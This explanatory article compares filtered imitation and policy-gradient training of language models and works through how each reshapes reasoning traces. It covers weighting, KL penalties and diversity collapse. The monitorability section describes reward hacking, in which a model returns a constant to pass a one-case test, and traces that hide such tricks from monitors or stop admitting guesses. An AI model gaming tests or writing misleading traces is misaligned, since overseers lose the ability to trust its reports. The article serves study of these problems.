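# How filtered imitation and policy-gradient training shape a model's reasoning traces

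## What are filtered imitation and policy gradient, and what is a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 may list the primes and add them one at a time before giving 77. The trace affects the answer because the model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already written, including any partial sums. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, shows the usual arrangement, in which a template instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another so that a program can separate the two.

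Developers improve such models largely by training them on their own attempts at problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. Two families of methods use the results to train the model. In filtered imitation, developers discard the failed attempts and train the model to reproduce the ones that passed. In policy gradient, they raise or lower the probability of each attempt in proportion to its score, usually measured against a baseline. Both methods score the final answer but train the model on the whole text, including the reasoning trace, so better answers are weak evidence of how the reasoning has changed.

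### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model does not hold one fixed response to each question. Given a question $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible text $y$, and it does so token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one):

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $T$ the length of the text. If the tokens in a three-token text have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the text has probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. Sampling means drawing a text from this distribution. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues explain in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), and lowering it favours the most probable tokens.

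Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the developer draws four samples.

| Trace | Text of the trace | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, and 60 + 42 = 102 | 102 | 1 |
| Lucky | 17 × 5 = 80, and 80 + 17 = 102 | 102 | 1 |
| Rounding | 20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 18, and 120 − 18 = 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Adding | 17 + 6 = 23 | 23 | 0 |

The last column is an outcome reward, a score computed from the final answer only. A teacher who read the working would mark these traces differently. The lucky trace gets full marks because its two mistakes cancel (the correct values are 17 × 5 = 85 and 80 + 17 = 97). The rounding trace uses a good method but gets nothing because of an error in the last subtraction.

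The pass rate is the probability that one sample passes the check. Two of the four samples pass, so the pass rate is about one half. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If $c$ of $n$ samples are right, the usual estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which Lambert gives in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on training methods. For the four samples in the table and $k=2$, the estimate is 5/6.

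### Filtered imitation

The developer compares each answer with 102, keeps the splitting and lucky traces and deletes the others. The model then trains on the kept texts as it would on texts that a person had written, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of kept pairs of question and text. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token contributes its own term. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one at 0.99 adds 0.01, and most of the training therefore goes into tokens that the model found unlikely. Nothing in the formula separates the trace from the answer, or sound steps from unsound ones: "80 + 17 = 102" gets the same treatment as "60 + 42 = 102". The rounding and adding traces do not appear at all.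 Their probability may fall anyway, since the probabilities of all texts sum to one and training has just raised some of them.

The developer then samples from the improved model and repeats the process. This loop is older than reasoning models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named it expert iteration and used it for the board game Hex. The expert was a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible moves, and the apprentice was a neural network that learned to imitate the search's choices. The network then guided the next search, which made the search stronger and gave the network better choices to imitate. In one test, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided search.

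With language models, the search is usually cruder. Researchers draw many samples and keep those that pass the check. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, drew 96 samples per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and trained on the rest.

*STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had earlier applied the loop to written reasoning with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. The model starts from a prompt with about ten worked examples and writes one trace per problem by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. A plain loop stalls because problems the model never solves supply no training examples. STaR's remedy, called rationalization, is to put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model arrives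 at the answer, the trace joins the training set with the hint deleted, as though the model had worked unaided. For 17 × 6, the developer would put 102 in the prompt and keep the derivation if it reached 102. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method scored 72.5%, about level with the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

Each round of STaR also trains the original pretrained model on the new dataset, instead of training the latest model further. Zelikman and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting. Havrilla and colleagues follow them and call the reset crucial for the best performance. The reset also matters for the trace, because changes from one round reach the next only through the sampled texts.

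One round of filtered imitation can improve a model's accuracy. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They began with a model fine-tuned on human solutions to school maths problems and drew up to 100 samples per question. They dropped traces with wrong answers, and any trace whose arithmetic failed when Python recomputed it, even if its answer was right. From the rest, they kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct traces per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Training on the distinct traces together with the human solutions raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Across the experiments, the number of distinct traces predicted the gain better than the raw number did.

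RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, comes from work on human preferences. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) draw $K$ samples for each prompt, score them with a reward model (a second network that predicts which response people would prefer), and keep the best one. Each stage of training continues from the current model, so changes to the weights accumulate. Later work also uses the name when responses are graded as right or wrong. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) draw four responses per problem and train on the correct ones.

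Singh and colleagues call their version ReST-EM. It samples at random where STaR decodes greedily, drops the hints, and restarts from the base model each time. Restarting left scores on the training task about the same and greatly improved scores on other tasks. They justify the loop by noting that filtering and then copying amounts to expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting samples and fitting a model to them. In the exact form of this procedure, neither step can reduce a certain lower bound on the log-probability of success, so the loop optimises reward in large, separate steps.

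| Method | Samples per problem | What survives the filter | Where each round of training starts | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Havrilla and colleagues) | 96 | Correct, no duplicates | Pretrained base model | Until validation score levels off |
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Correct | Pretrained base model | Until performance levels off |
| RFT | Up to 100 | Correct, arithmetic verified, one per list of equations | Pretrained base model | 1 |
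| RAFT | $K$ | Highest reward | Current model | Until reward levels off |
| ReST-EM | Many | Correct | Pretrained base model | A few |

### Policy gradient

In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions, and here the policy is the model itself. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible. There is an obstacle: the check is a program that returns 0 or 1, and nobody can differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. An identity gets round this:

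$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts that the model samples, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. The right-hand side needs only samples and their scores. REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient algorithm, uses it directly:

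$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REINFORCE}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - b)\,\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $r_i$ the reward of sample $y_i$, and $b$ a baseline, a number that stands for the typical reward. Subtracting a fixed $b$ leaves the average gradient as it was, because probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are and the extra term averages to zero. What it reduces is the noise. With $b$ = 0.5 in the example, the splitting and lucky traces get a weight of +0.5 and the rounding and adding traces −0.5.

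Negative samples are failed outputs that training makes less likely in this way. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failed outputs contribute nothing to the gradient, which is then the same as in filtered imitation on fresh samples. Xiong and colleagues score failures at −1, so training makes them less likely even without a baseline. They liken the result to fine-tuning on the good samples and unlearning the bad ones.

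Strict REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and then needs new ones. That is expensive when traces are long; Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, a fully open reasoning model, generating text took 5 to 14 times as much computing as the training updates. Reusing a batch carelessly is worse, though. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tried it on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, and got an average of −0.39. Their own algorithm, PPO, scored 0.82. It makes several updates per batch and limits how far each batch can move the policy:

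$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tokens. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected at that point, and clip keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than it was at sampling, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens to lowering its probability once it is 20% less probable.

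The expected reward in $A_t$ comes from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the eventual reward from a partial text. After "20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 18", a good value function would predict success, so most of the penalty for the failure would apply to "112". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the score usually comes only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every earlier token, and that the value function is typically about as large as the model itself.

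The alternative in *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimization, GRPO. It removes the value function and compares each sample with the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

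$G$ is the number of samples in the group, std the standard deviation of their rewards, $|y_i|$ the length of sample $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the PPO ratio for token $t$ of that sample. In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of the splitting and lucky traces gets an advantage of +1, and every token of the rounding and adding traces gets −1, including the true statement that 20 × 6 = 120. If all four samples had passed or all had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the group would contribute no push. Lambert notes that some recent training recipes drop such groups and refill the batch.

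The last term of the loss penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over texts sampled from the trained model, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Texts that the reference model would almost never write raise this average sharply, which is why Dong and colleagues, who offer the penalty as an option in RAFT, prefer this form of the divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

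In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can be weak. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and $\beta$ = 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 samples and $\beta$ = 0.001, and it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version rather than from the starting point. According to Lambert, developers now often set $\beta$ to zero for single-turn maths problems, though they have begun to use the penalty again when training on long tasks with tools. Clipping also varies. A variant called DAPO widens the upper bound, and one called CISPO clips the weight on a token's update where PPO would drop the update.

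*DeepSeek-R1* gives an idea of what this can do to a trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek-AI trained by GRPO alone, earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work. No term in the reward mentioned length or second thoughts. (The final DeepSeek-R1 used both families of methods in turn.)

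### What training can do to a trace

A trace is legible if a person can read and follow it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and a reader who knows only one of the languages can't follow all of it.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. STaR's rationalized traces show how a trace can fail to do this. The model writes them with the answer already in its prompt, but once that hint is removed, the text reads as if the model had worked the answer out. Such a trace may still be legible, and every step in it may be valid.

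Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect a given behaviour of the model, so it depends on the behaviour. In an example from Lambert, a model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the only test is that the tenth equals 55. A function that always returns 55 passes. If the model writes in the trace that the test covers only one case and a constant will do, a monitor can catch the trick. But someone who reads only the trace will miss it if the trace discusses recursion and the code returns a constant. Developers and outside evaluators care because a trace may reveal cheating or a harmful plan that isn't visible in the final answer. If training on answers makes traces unreadable or misleading, they lose that warning while the scores keep rising.

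The constant function is also an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The flaw may be in a test suite, as it is here, or in a reward model. Dong and colleagues describe algorithms that exploit a reward model's imperfections to get a high score.

Diversity collapse is when a model loses alternative ways of solving a problem during training. A model that used to multiply sometimes by splitting and sometimes by rounding may end up only splitting, and then do worse on 99 × 6, where rounding is easier. Researchers often track this with entropy, $-\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which measures in bits how spread out the model's choices are. Entropy is one bit if the model picks evenly between two fixed texts, and zero if it always writes the same text. It is only a proxy for the diversity of methods, since wording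 the same method in different ways can also raise it.

Feedback spillover is a change in the reasoning trace caused by reward or penalty applied only to the final output. For example, if a developer penalises final answers that admit to guessing, the model may also stop admitting it in the trace, because the same weights produce both.

### Why imitation looks gentler

Filtered imitation seems likely to disturb a trace less than policy gradient does, because it trains only on texts that the model has already written and that passed a check. It never directly lowers the probability of any sample, and most of its variants repeatedly restart from the base model. A person can also read the selected samples before training on them, which Dong and colleagues list as an advantage of RAFT because it helps against reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* favours policy gradient because it gives the model more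 freedom. The paper hypothesises that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model can explore, and that unrestricted training may find better, "non-human-like" routes. Traces that follow such routes might be harder for people to read.

Still, this expectation is less certain than it looks. Policy gradient also trains on texts the model has written, and clipping and the KL penalty are meant to keep the model from changing too fast. Imitation without a restart can also change a model a great deal. Singh and colleagues warn that a close relative of RAFT, which imitates its own successes batch by batch, can diverge significantly from the pretrained model. Zelikman and colleagues present STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient, in which the filter is a reward of zero for every trace that doesn't reach the correct answer.

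## How strongly does each method push on the words of a trace?

For a single update on fresh samples, filtered imitation and REINFORCE push a model in the same direction. Let $P$ stand for the pass rate on one problem, which is the total probability of all the texts that pass the check:

$$P=\sum_{y\ \text{passes}}p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

With a reward of 1 for those texts and 0 for all others, the average reward is just $P$, and the identity behind the policy gradient becomes

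$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta P$$

So REINFORCE climbs the pass rate itself. Filtered imitation averages $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the passing samples only. They are a fraction $P$ of the total, so its average step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ passes}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P}=\nabla_\theta\log P$$

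The two steps differ only in length, with the imitation step longer by a factor of $1/P$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this difference for a batch of $N$ samples, of which $K$ pass. Both methods sum the same $K$ gradients, but REINFORCE divides the sum by $N$ and imitation divides it by $K$. When four samples in ten pass, the imitation step is 2.5 times as long. This counts against the idea that imitation is the gentler method, at least for the first step.

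### Easy problems and hard problems

If there were only one problem, a change of learning rate would cancel the factor $1/P$, but training sets contain many problems, and the factor determines which of them shape the model most. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the objective that each algorithm maximises. It is $P$ for REINFORCE, $\log P$ for filtered imitation (approximately, when the number of samples is finite), and $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$ for an idealised GRPO. The derivative of each objective with respect to $P$ is the weight that multiplies $\nabla_\theta P$ on each problem.

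| Method | Weight | $P=0.05$ | $P=0.40$ | $P=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered imitation, equal weight per solved problem | $1/P$ | 20 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| The same with 8 samples per problem | $(1-(1-P)^8)/P$ | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The weight for imitation with 8 samples is lower on the hard problem because 66% of the time all eight samples fail and the problem contributes nothing.

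These weights can be misleading, because $\nabla_\theta P$ is small when a problem is very hard or very easy. Suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the success probability, with $P=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $P$ is $P(1-P)$, so at $P=0.05$ the push on $z$ is 0.05 for REINFORCE, 0.95 for imitation with unlimited samples and 0.22 for GRPO. At $P=0.95$ it is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.22. Imitation therefore pushes much harder on problems the model rarely solves than on those it almost always solves, while GRPO pushes equally hard on both. GRPO's push in this simple model is greatest at $P=0.5$ and vanishes at 0 and 1, which fits the advice in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to train on problems of intermediate difficulty.

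The $1/P$ weight also depends on whether a developer pools all the kept texts into one dataset. If so, a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 supplies nineteen times as many texts as one with 0.05, which cancels the factor $1/P$ and leaves the same weights as REINFORCE's. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) identify this bias towards easy prompts as a weakness of giving every prompt the same number of samples. When they allocated samples according to each prompt's pass rate and the size of its gradients, training converged two to four times faster.

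Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to plain $P$. All of them reach their maximum when every problem has a pass rate of 1, so a flexible enough model would end up equally accurate under each. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the choice considerably affects how training progresses. Its method, MaxRL, averages over the passing samples and subtracts the average over all samples to reduce noise, so it is close to filtered imitation with one step per fresh batch. On ImageNet, a task of sorting photographs into classes, REINFORCE barely improved from a low initial pass rate, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary supervised training. The two positions are compatible, since Davis and Recht grant that the rescaling may affect the course of training. But real training runs stop well before the optimum, so the rescaling can also affect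 the accuracy of the final model.

### Credit for words that did nothing

Both methods give every token of a successful trace equal credit, including any mistakes, as with the lucky trace for 17 × 6. If a trace opens with "Okay, let me see" and ends in the right answer, that filler gets as much credit as the decisive step.

Over many fresh samples, part of this unearned credit cancels. If half of all traces open with "Okay" and the opening has no bearing on success, then about half of the passing traces will open with it too, and copying them leaves the habit as it was. In general, let $h$ be the text so far and $v$ a candidate for the next token. The average push on $v$ is proportional to

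$$p_\theta(v\mid h)\,\big(Q(h,v)-V(h)\big)$$

where $V(h)$ is the chance of eventually passing from $h$ and $Q(h,v)$ the chance once $v$ has been added. Filler has $Q=V$ and gets no push on average. A mistake that tends to be cancelled by a later mistake can have $Q>V$, and then both methods reinforce it.

The cancellation needs many samples. If a developer keeps only four traces for a problem and trains on them several times, and all four happen to open with "Okay", the model learns the opening along with the arithmetic. REINFORCE picks up the same kind of noise from each batch, but the noise differs between batches and partly cancels out.

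GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, divides each sample's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct 50-token trace therefore gets four times the push of a token in a correct 200-token trace from the same group. Among incorrect traces in the group, each token of a longer trace gets a smaller penalty.

### Old samples and fresh ones

The methods begin to differ after the first step. Policy gradient draws new samples from the updated model (or briefly reuses a batch, with corrections), whereas filtered imitation keeps training on texts the old model wrote.

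An inequality shows how this changes the push. Let $p_0$ be the model that wrote the samples and $u=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)$ the factor by which a text's probability has changed since then. The current model's average reward equals the average of $u\,r$ over the old samples. Since $u\ge 1+\ln u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[u\,r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(1+\ln u)\,r\big]$$

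and the only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $r\ln p_\theta$, the objective of filtered imitation. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, interpret fine-tuning on filtered data in this way, as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a general version of the bound from the same inequality.

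At $u=1$ the two sides are equal and have the same slope, so the first steps agree. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the gap then widens as the model moves away from the one that wrote the samples. For a text that has become ten times as probable, $u$ is 10 but $1+\ln u$ is only 3.3. In its gradient, policy gradient weights each successful text by $u$, so a text that has already become more probable counts for more in the next step, while imitation keeps every weight at 1.

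Qin and Springenberg put the factor $u$ back into the imitation loss to tighten the bound, and report 66.7% on AIME 2024. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports less success with the reweighted loss. It averaged 31.86 in one comparison, against 30.28 for plain fine-tuning, and did worse than plain fine-tuning on some benchmarks, so being closer to reinforcement learning evidently does not guarantee a better model.

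### Filtering as conditioning

If the developer has plenty of samples and trains on them to convergence, the model ends up reproducing the distribution of the kept texts:

$$q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_0(y\mid x)/P & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $P$ the pass rate of $p_0$. This is conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory, the old distribution given that the check succeeds. Every passing text becomes $1/P$ times as probable, so the proportions among passing texts stay as they were. The KL divergence is easy to read off, because the log of the ratio is the same for every text that $q$ can produce:

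$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\ln(1/P)$$

Exact filtering produces a divergence from $p_0$ of 0.05 nats at a pass rate of 0.95, 0.92 nats at 0.40 and 3.0 nats at 0.05 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). No method can reach a perfect pass rate with a smaller divergence, because the divergence of any always-passing model from $p_0$ is $\ln(1/P)$ plus its divergence from $q$. A second round of filtering on the same problem changes nothing, since every sample already passes.

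The expectation-maximization reading of filtering leads to the same place. Yao and colleagues treat the trace as a hidden variable between the question and the answer. For any distribution $Q$ over passing texts,

$$\ln P_\theta\;\ge\;\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the pass rate of the model in training. The expectation step picks the $Q$ that turns this into an equality, which is the current model conditioned on passing. Sampling and discarding failures is a way of drawing from it. The maximization step then holds $Q$ fixed and trains the model towards it. On one problem with unlimited samples, a single round would finish the job. Developers run several because samples are limited, because some problems yield no success at first, and because training on one problem changes how the model behaves on the others. STaR departs from the scheme, as Yao and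 colleagues point out, because it decodes greedily where the theory calls for random draws.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has almost the same target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the known solution to the problem of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $p_0$:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

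Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the reward is 0 or 1, every passing text gains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$ over every failing one, so the proportions among passing texts again stay the same. With $\beta=1$, a pass rate of 0.40 rises to 0.64. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $p^*$ approaches $q$.

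Fan (2026) shows in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that fine-tuning on the original model's samples, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, has this same $p^*$ as its target. The two methods then differ only in how they measure distance to it. Weighted fine-tuning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|p_\theta)$, which grows large if the model omits a trace that the target contains. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, which grows large if the model writes traces that the target nearly rules out. If the model can match $p^*$ exactly, doing so minimises both. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods whose training signals had the same granularity made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but their updates diverged as coverage got worse.

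The agreement depends on a penalty large enough to matter and a fixed reference model. Many recent training runs have neither. With $\beta=0$, no term in the objective preserves the relative proportions of correct traces.

### Three traces for one problem

Suppose a model answers a problem with a clear correct trace 30% of the time, a terse correct trace 10% of the time, and wrong traces the remaining 60%, for a pass rate of 0.40. Exact filtering raises the probability of the clear trace to 0.75 and the terse one to 0.25, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original.

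For policy gradient, give each of the three options a logit, a number that the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating and normalising. The derivative of the pass rate with respect to the logit of an option with probability $\pi$ and reward $r$ is $\pi(r-P)$, so a step of size one changes the logits as follows:

- clear: $0.30\times(1-0.40)=+0.18$
- terse: $0.10\times(1-0.40)=+0.06$
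- wrong: $0.60\times(0-0.40)=-0.24$

The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both correct traces became more likely, but the clear one gained more, and the ratio between them rose from 3.0 to 3.4. The check gave both traces the same reward, so the clear trace gained more only because it was more likely to begin with.

The first imitation step has the same flaw. It changes the logits by 0.45, 0.15 and −0.60, which is the same direction at 2.5 times the length. Later imitation steps correct this because the target stays fixed. The push on each logit is the gap between the option's share of the kept texts and its current probability, so the push on the clear trace shrinks as its probability nears 0.75, while the terse trace's probability is still rising. With steps of this size, the ratio of clear to terse rises to about 4.6 after three steps and then falls back towards 3. A developer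 who stops early gets a model that favours the common trace more than the data do.

Policy gradient has no fixed target to pull it back. In the limit of small steps and with no sampling noise, the ratio reaches 8 at a pass rate of 90% and 24 at 99%.

| Training | Clear | Terse | Wrong | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Exact filtering | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
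| Policy gradient to a 90% pass rate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Policy gradient to a 99% pass rate | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

At 99% the terse trace is less than half as probable as before training, although it was right every time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) isolates this kind of loss by taking the entropy of the methods used in correct, valid solutions only, and exponentiating it to get an effective number of methods. Moving probability from wrong traces to right ones does not count as collapse by this measure. Here the number starts at 1.75, stays there under exact filtering, and falls to 1.18 under policy gradient.

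On a single problem, the weights $1$, $1/P$ and $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ change how fast the model moves along this path but not the path itself. So a developer who filters each fresh batch, takes one small imitation step and then samples again will, on average, follow the policy-gradient path. The protection comes from fitting a fixed set of old samples, and discarding the failures contributes little to it.

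All this assumes that each trace has its own logit. In a real network the traces share weights, so raising one trace's logit may also raise the logit of a similar trace. The numbers are therefore only an illustration of the mechanism, and we can't use them to predict how a particular model will behave.

### Why common correct traces crowd out rare ones

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) make a general argument from this mechanism in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The objective has the same value however the model divides its probability among correct solutions, so a model that always writes one correct solution and a model that spreads its probability over fifty are both optimal. Which one training produces depends on the training dynamics. They group solutions by strategy and show that, for two correct strategies with current probabilities $\pi_1>\pi_2$, the expected change in the log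 of their ratio at each step is proportional to $\pi_1-\pi_2$, so on average the more likely strategy extends its lead, and does so faster as the lead grows.

This can happen even when all strategies start out equally likely. A finite batch will contain more of one strategy than another by chance, the update makes that strategy more likely, and later updates widen the gap. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues saw GRPO collapse from a uniform start onto an arbitrary one of the three. Once a strategy's probability is far below one over the group size, it seldom appears in a batch and is unlikely to recover.

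By the same argument, maximising reward without a penalty forces a language model to collapse only if a single text has the highest reward. When thousands of texts tie at a reward of 1, the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it, so Korbak and colleagues' claim that collapse is unavoidable doesn't hold in that case.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives expected dynamics in which the probability left on wrong answers tends to spread out evenly, provided the check is informative. This happens because the mistakes that appear most often lose the most probability. A model's errors may therefore become more varied while its correct solutions become more alike.

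Small batches add to the pressure. With 8 samples, the terse trace in the example fails to appear $0.9^8=43\%$ of the time. Some of those batches contain only failures, which give GRPO nothing to learn from and so do no harm. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for the harmful case, in which a batch of $N$ has both passes and failures but no instance of a particular correct trace with probability $\tau$:

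$$(1-\tau)^N-(P-\tau)^N-(1-P)^N$$

With $\tau=0.10$ and $P=0.40$, this probability is 36% for 2 samples, 52% for 4, 41% for 8 and 3% for 32. The risk is highest at intermediate group sizes, which many developers use to save compute, because very small groups often provide no learning signal and large ones usually include the rare trace. Plyusov and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. At intermediate group sizes, the total probability of a correct output rose quickly while many individual correct outputs became less likely.

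Their remedy is to shrink the update on problems the model already solves often, where GRPO's weight rises again. With 8 samples per problem, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3. The result is some evidence that the mechanism operates in real language models as well as toy ones, although smaller updates on easy problems could also help for other reasons.

Filtered imitation can also miss a trace when sampling, and the effect can be harsher than in policy-gradient training. If the terse trace is absent from the kept texts and training runs to convergence, the target gives it no probability, whereas a single policy-gradient update would only have lowered its probability a little. Drawing more samples reduces this risk. The chance of missing a trace with 10% probability is 66% with the four samples per problem that Xiong and colleagues used, and about 1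 in 25,000 with the 96 that Havrilla and colleagues drew. Yuan and colleagues went further and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. If the clear and terse traces use different equations, each gets a probability of 0.50, a shift of 1.06 nats. Lochab and colleagues argue that this even division is ideal because it loses least if a change in conditions disables some of the correct solutions.

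### The Markov-chain analysis

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about filtering in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*. They model reasoning as a walk through layers of states, each representing a statement in the argument. An easy path uses only transitions to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and a hard path includes at least one low-probability transition. They prove that REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO, all without a KL penalty, eventually drive the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero. The trained model then fails on problems that only a hard path can solve.

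They also simulated a chain with four layers of two states each. The last column here follows from their figures.

| Training | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths | Hard share of valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
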